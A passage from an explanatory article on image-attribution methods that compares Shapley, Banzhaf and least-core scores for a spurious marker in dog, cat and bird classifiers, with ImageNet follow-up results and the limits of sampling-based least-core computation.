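Two conditions limit the marker's score. The map must be complete, and the cat's two patches must receive at least their own score minus the largest shortfall, ε. The marker can then get at most its effect on the whole cat plus ε. In the first row ε is 3, so the limit is −2 + 3 = 1. Nagarajan and colleagues use this limit to prove that

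average-based value − least-core score ≥ Σ wⱼ(rⱼ − r_m) − ε

Here rⱼ is the marker's average effect when j other patches are visible, wⱼ is the weight that the Banzhaf or Shapley value gives to rⱼ, and r_m is the effect when all the others are visible. In the first row, the effects are 4, 4 and −2. For the Shapley value, the right-hand side is (6 + 6 + 0)/3 − 3 = 1, which equals the gap in the table. If ε is large, the right-hand side can be negative, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

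### The marker experiment

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. A marker appeared on all the dog pictures, 30 per cent of the cat pictures and none of the bird pictures. They divided each picture into an 8 by 8 grid and explained the raw cat score for correctly classified cat pictures that had the marker.

The experiment used 100 pictures for each network, selected because the marker's effect on the cat score reversed between low-scoring and high-scoring masked versions of the picture. On average, the marker raised the score in the fifth of masked versions that had the lowest cat scores before it was added, and lowered it in the fifth that had the highest. On ResNet-50, it added an average of 0.351 points in the low-scoring fifth and subtracted 0.373 in the high-scoring fifth. On ViT-B/16, it added 0.917 and subtracted 1.331. Because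 the pictures were selected for this reversal, the experiment shows how the methods treat it, not how often it occurs.

The next table gives the average score for patches that are at least 40 per cent covered by the marker. Only 74 of the ResNet-50 pictures and 80 of the ViT-B/16 pictures had such a patch.

| Network | Shapley value | Banzhaf value, p = 0.5 | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
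| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

The result is clear on ViT-B/16, where both averages give the marker positive credit and the least core gives it negative credit. On ResNet-50, the least-core score is also slightly positive, and the Banzhaf value is only 0.035 higher.

To test the effect of set size, Nagarajan and colleagues treated the whole marker as one part and varied p, the probability that each other patch is present. The table gives the marker's weighted Banzhaf value minus its total least-core score, which does not change with p.

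| Network | p = 0.2 | p = 0.35 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.65 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.457 | 0.243 | 0.091 | −0.030 | −0.145 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.742 | 1.208 | 0.610 | 0.132 | −0.093 |

The marker's value falls as more of the cat becomes visible, and at p = 0.8 it is below the least-core score on both networks. By the same measure, the gap for the Shapley value was 0.138 on ResNet-50 and 0.703 on ViT-B/16. The difference between the averages and the least core therefore depends heavily on which set sizes the averages give the most weight.

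The least-core scores are approximate. An exact calculation needs one condition for each of the 2⁶⁴ sets of patches, but the experiment used only 6,400 random sets plus the blank and full pictures. Each patch had a one-half chance of being in a random set, so about 97 per cent of the random sets contained between 24 and 40 patches. The theorem depends on the set containing every patch except the marker, which the sample almost certainly missed. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the measured gap, although the gap has the predicted sign.

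Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, found that such sampling lowers precision. They built artificial games with 10 or 14 players, in which some players helped most groups but harmed the most valuable ones. With every group included, the least core with the smallest sum of squares identified the harmful players with an average precision of 1.000, against 0.794 for the Shapley value. With a random tenth of the groups, these figures fell to 0.879 and 0.546. The least core still did better, but with 64 patches no one can sample anywhere near a tenth of the groups.

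The rule for choosing among the least-core maps can also change the scores. In one six-player game, a standard solver gave two identical harmful players +5 and −25, while choosing the map with the smallest sum of squares gave each −10. The Shapley value was +3 for both. The description of the marker experiment doesn't specify a rule, so some of its scores may depend on the solver.

### Whether credit on the marker is an error

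*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model. If a map is judged by the features that determine the label, any credit it gives the red marker is wrong, because the marker is not part of a cat. But an attribution map is supposed to show which features influence the model, and the marker does influence the cat score.

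Positive credit for the marker is plausible, because in training markers appeared only in pictures of dogs and cats, never birds. The network may have learned to treat the marker as weak evidence for "cat" when most of the cat is hidden. In that case, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are correct that the marker raises the cat score on average over the masked pictures used to compute them, but it would be wrong to conclude that it also raises the score of the complete picture.

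For the complete picture, occlusion is a simpler test than the least core and takes two runs of the classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the picture lowers the class score, which is the same as the region having a negative occlusion score. They rightly object that relying only on nearly complete pictures can hide the marker's helpful effect in other contexts, but the least core also reduces both effects to one number. In the example, a reader can't recover the gain of 4 or the loss of 2 from the score of 1. Reporting the marker's effect at several values of p would show both.

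The experiment also has no correct score to compare with those of the three methods, because it fixes where the marker is but not how much credit it deserves. A lower score is therefore not necessarily more accurate. The least core is still useful, because a large gap between it and the Shapley value can indicate a region whose effect changes with its surroundings.

### From controlled tests to ordinary photographs

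Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet photographs, using 7 by 7 grids. They started with regions that most human annotators considered separate from the main object, such as the fire in a picture of a stove. They kept the regions that raised the class score in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones, which left 354 for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50, the average total credit was 2.34 with the Shapley value and 1.26 with the least core, and the Shapley value was higher for 82.5 per cent of the regions. For random control regions, the average was higher with the least core (0.84) than with the Shapley value (0.61).

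The effect therefore isn't limited to artificial markers. But these regions were strictly selected, and Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the results do not describe ImageNet pictures in general. The least core also doesn't reliably give harmful regions negative scores, since its average for these regions was well above zero.

The other tests are informative mainly when a method fails. Grad-CAM assigns credit to the cut-off strip, which is an error however the network reasons internally, and anyone using Grad-CAM on an ordinary network has to allow for the same error. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method can assign no credit to disconnected cells and still misjudge the evidence inside the right cell, or succeed on a counting network because that network has no redundancy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-set networks do not fully resemble trained ones, and they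 did not test transformers.

Evidence in ordinary photographs is rarely as easy to isolate as a red marker or a coloured pixel. A dog's fur, shape and surroundings overlap, and a network may use combinations of them that no one can mark on the image. The researchers in the marker experiment also knew which patches to examine, and averaged the scores over dozens of pictures. Someone explaining a single photograph has 64 scores, each with some sampling error, and doesn't know which region might be misleading the network.
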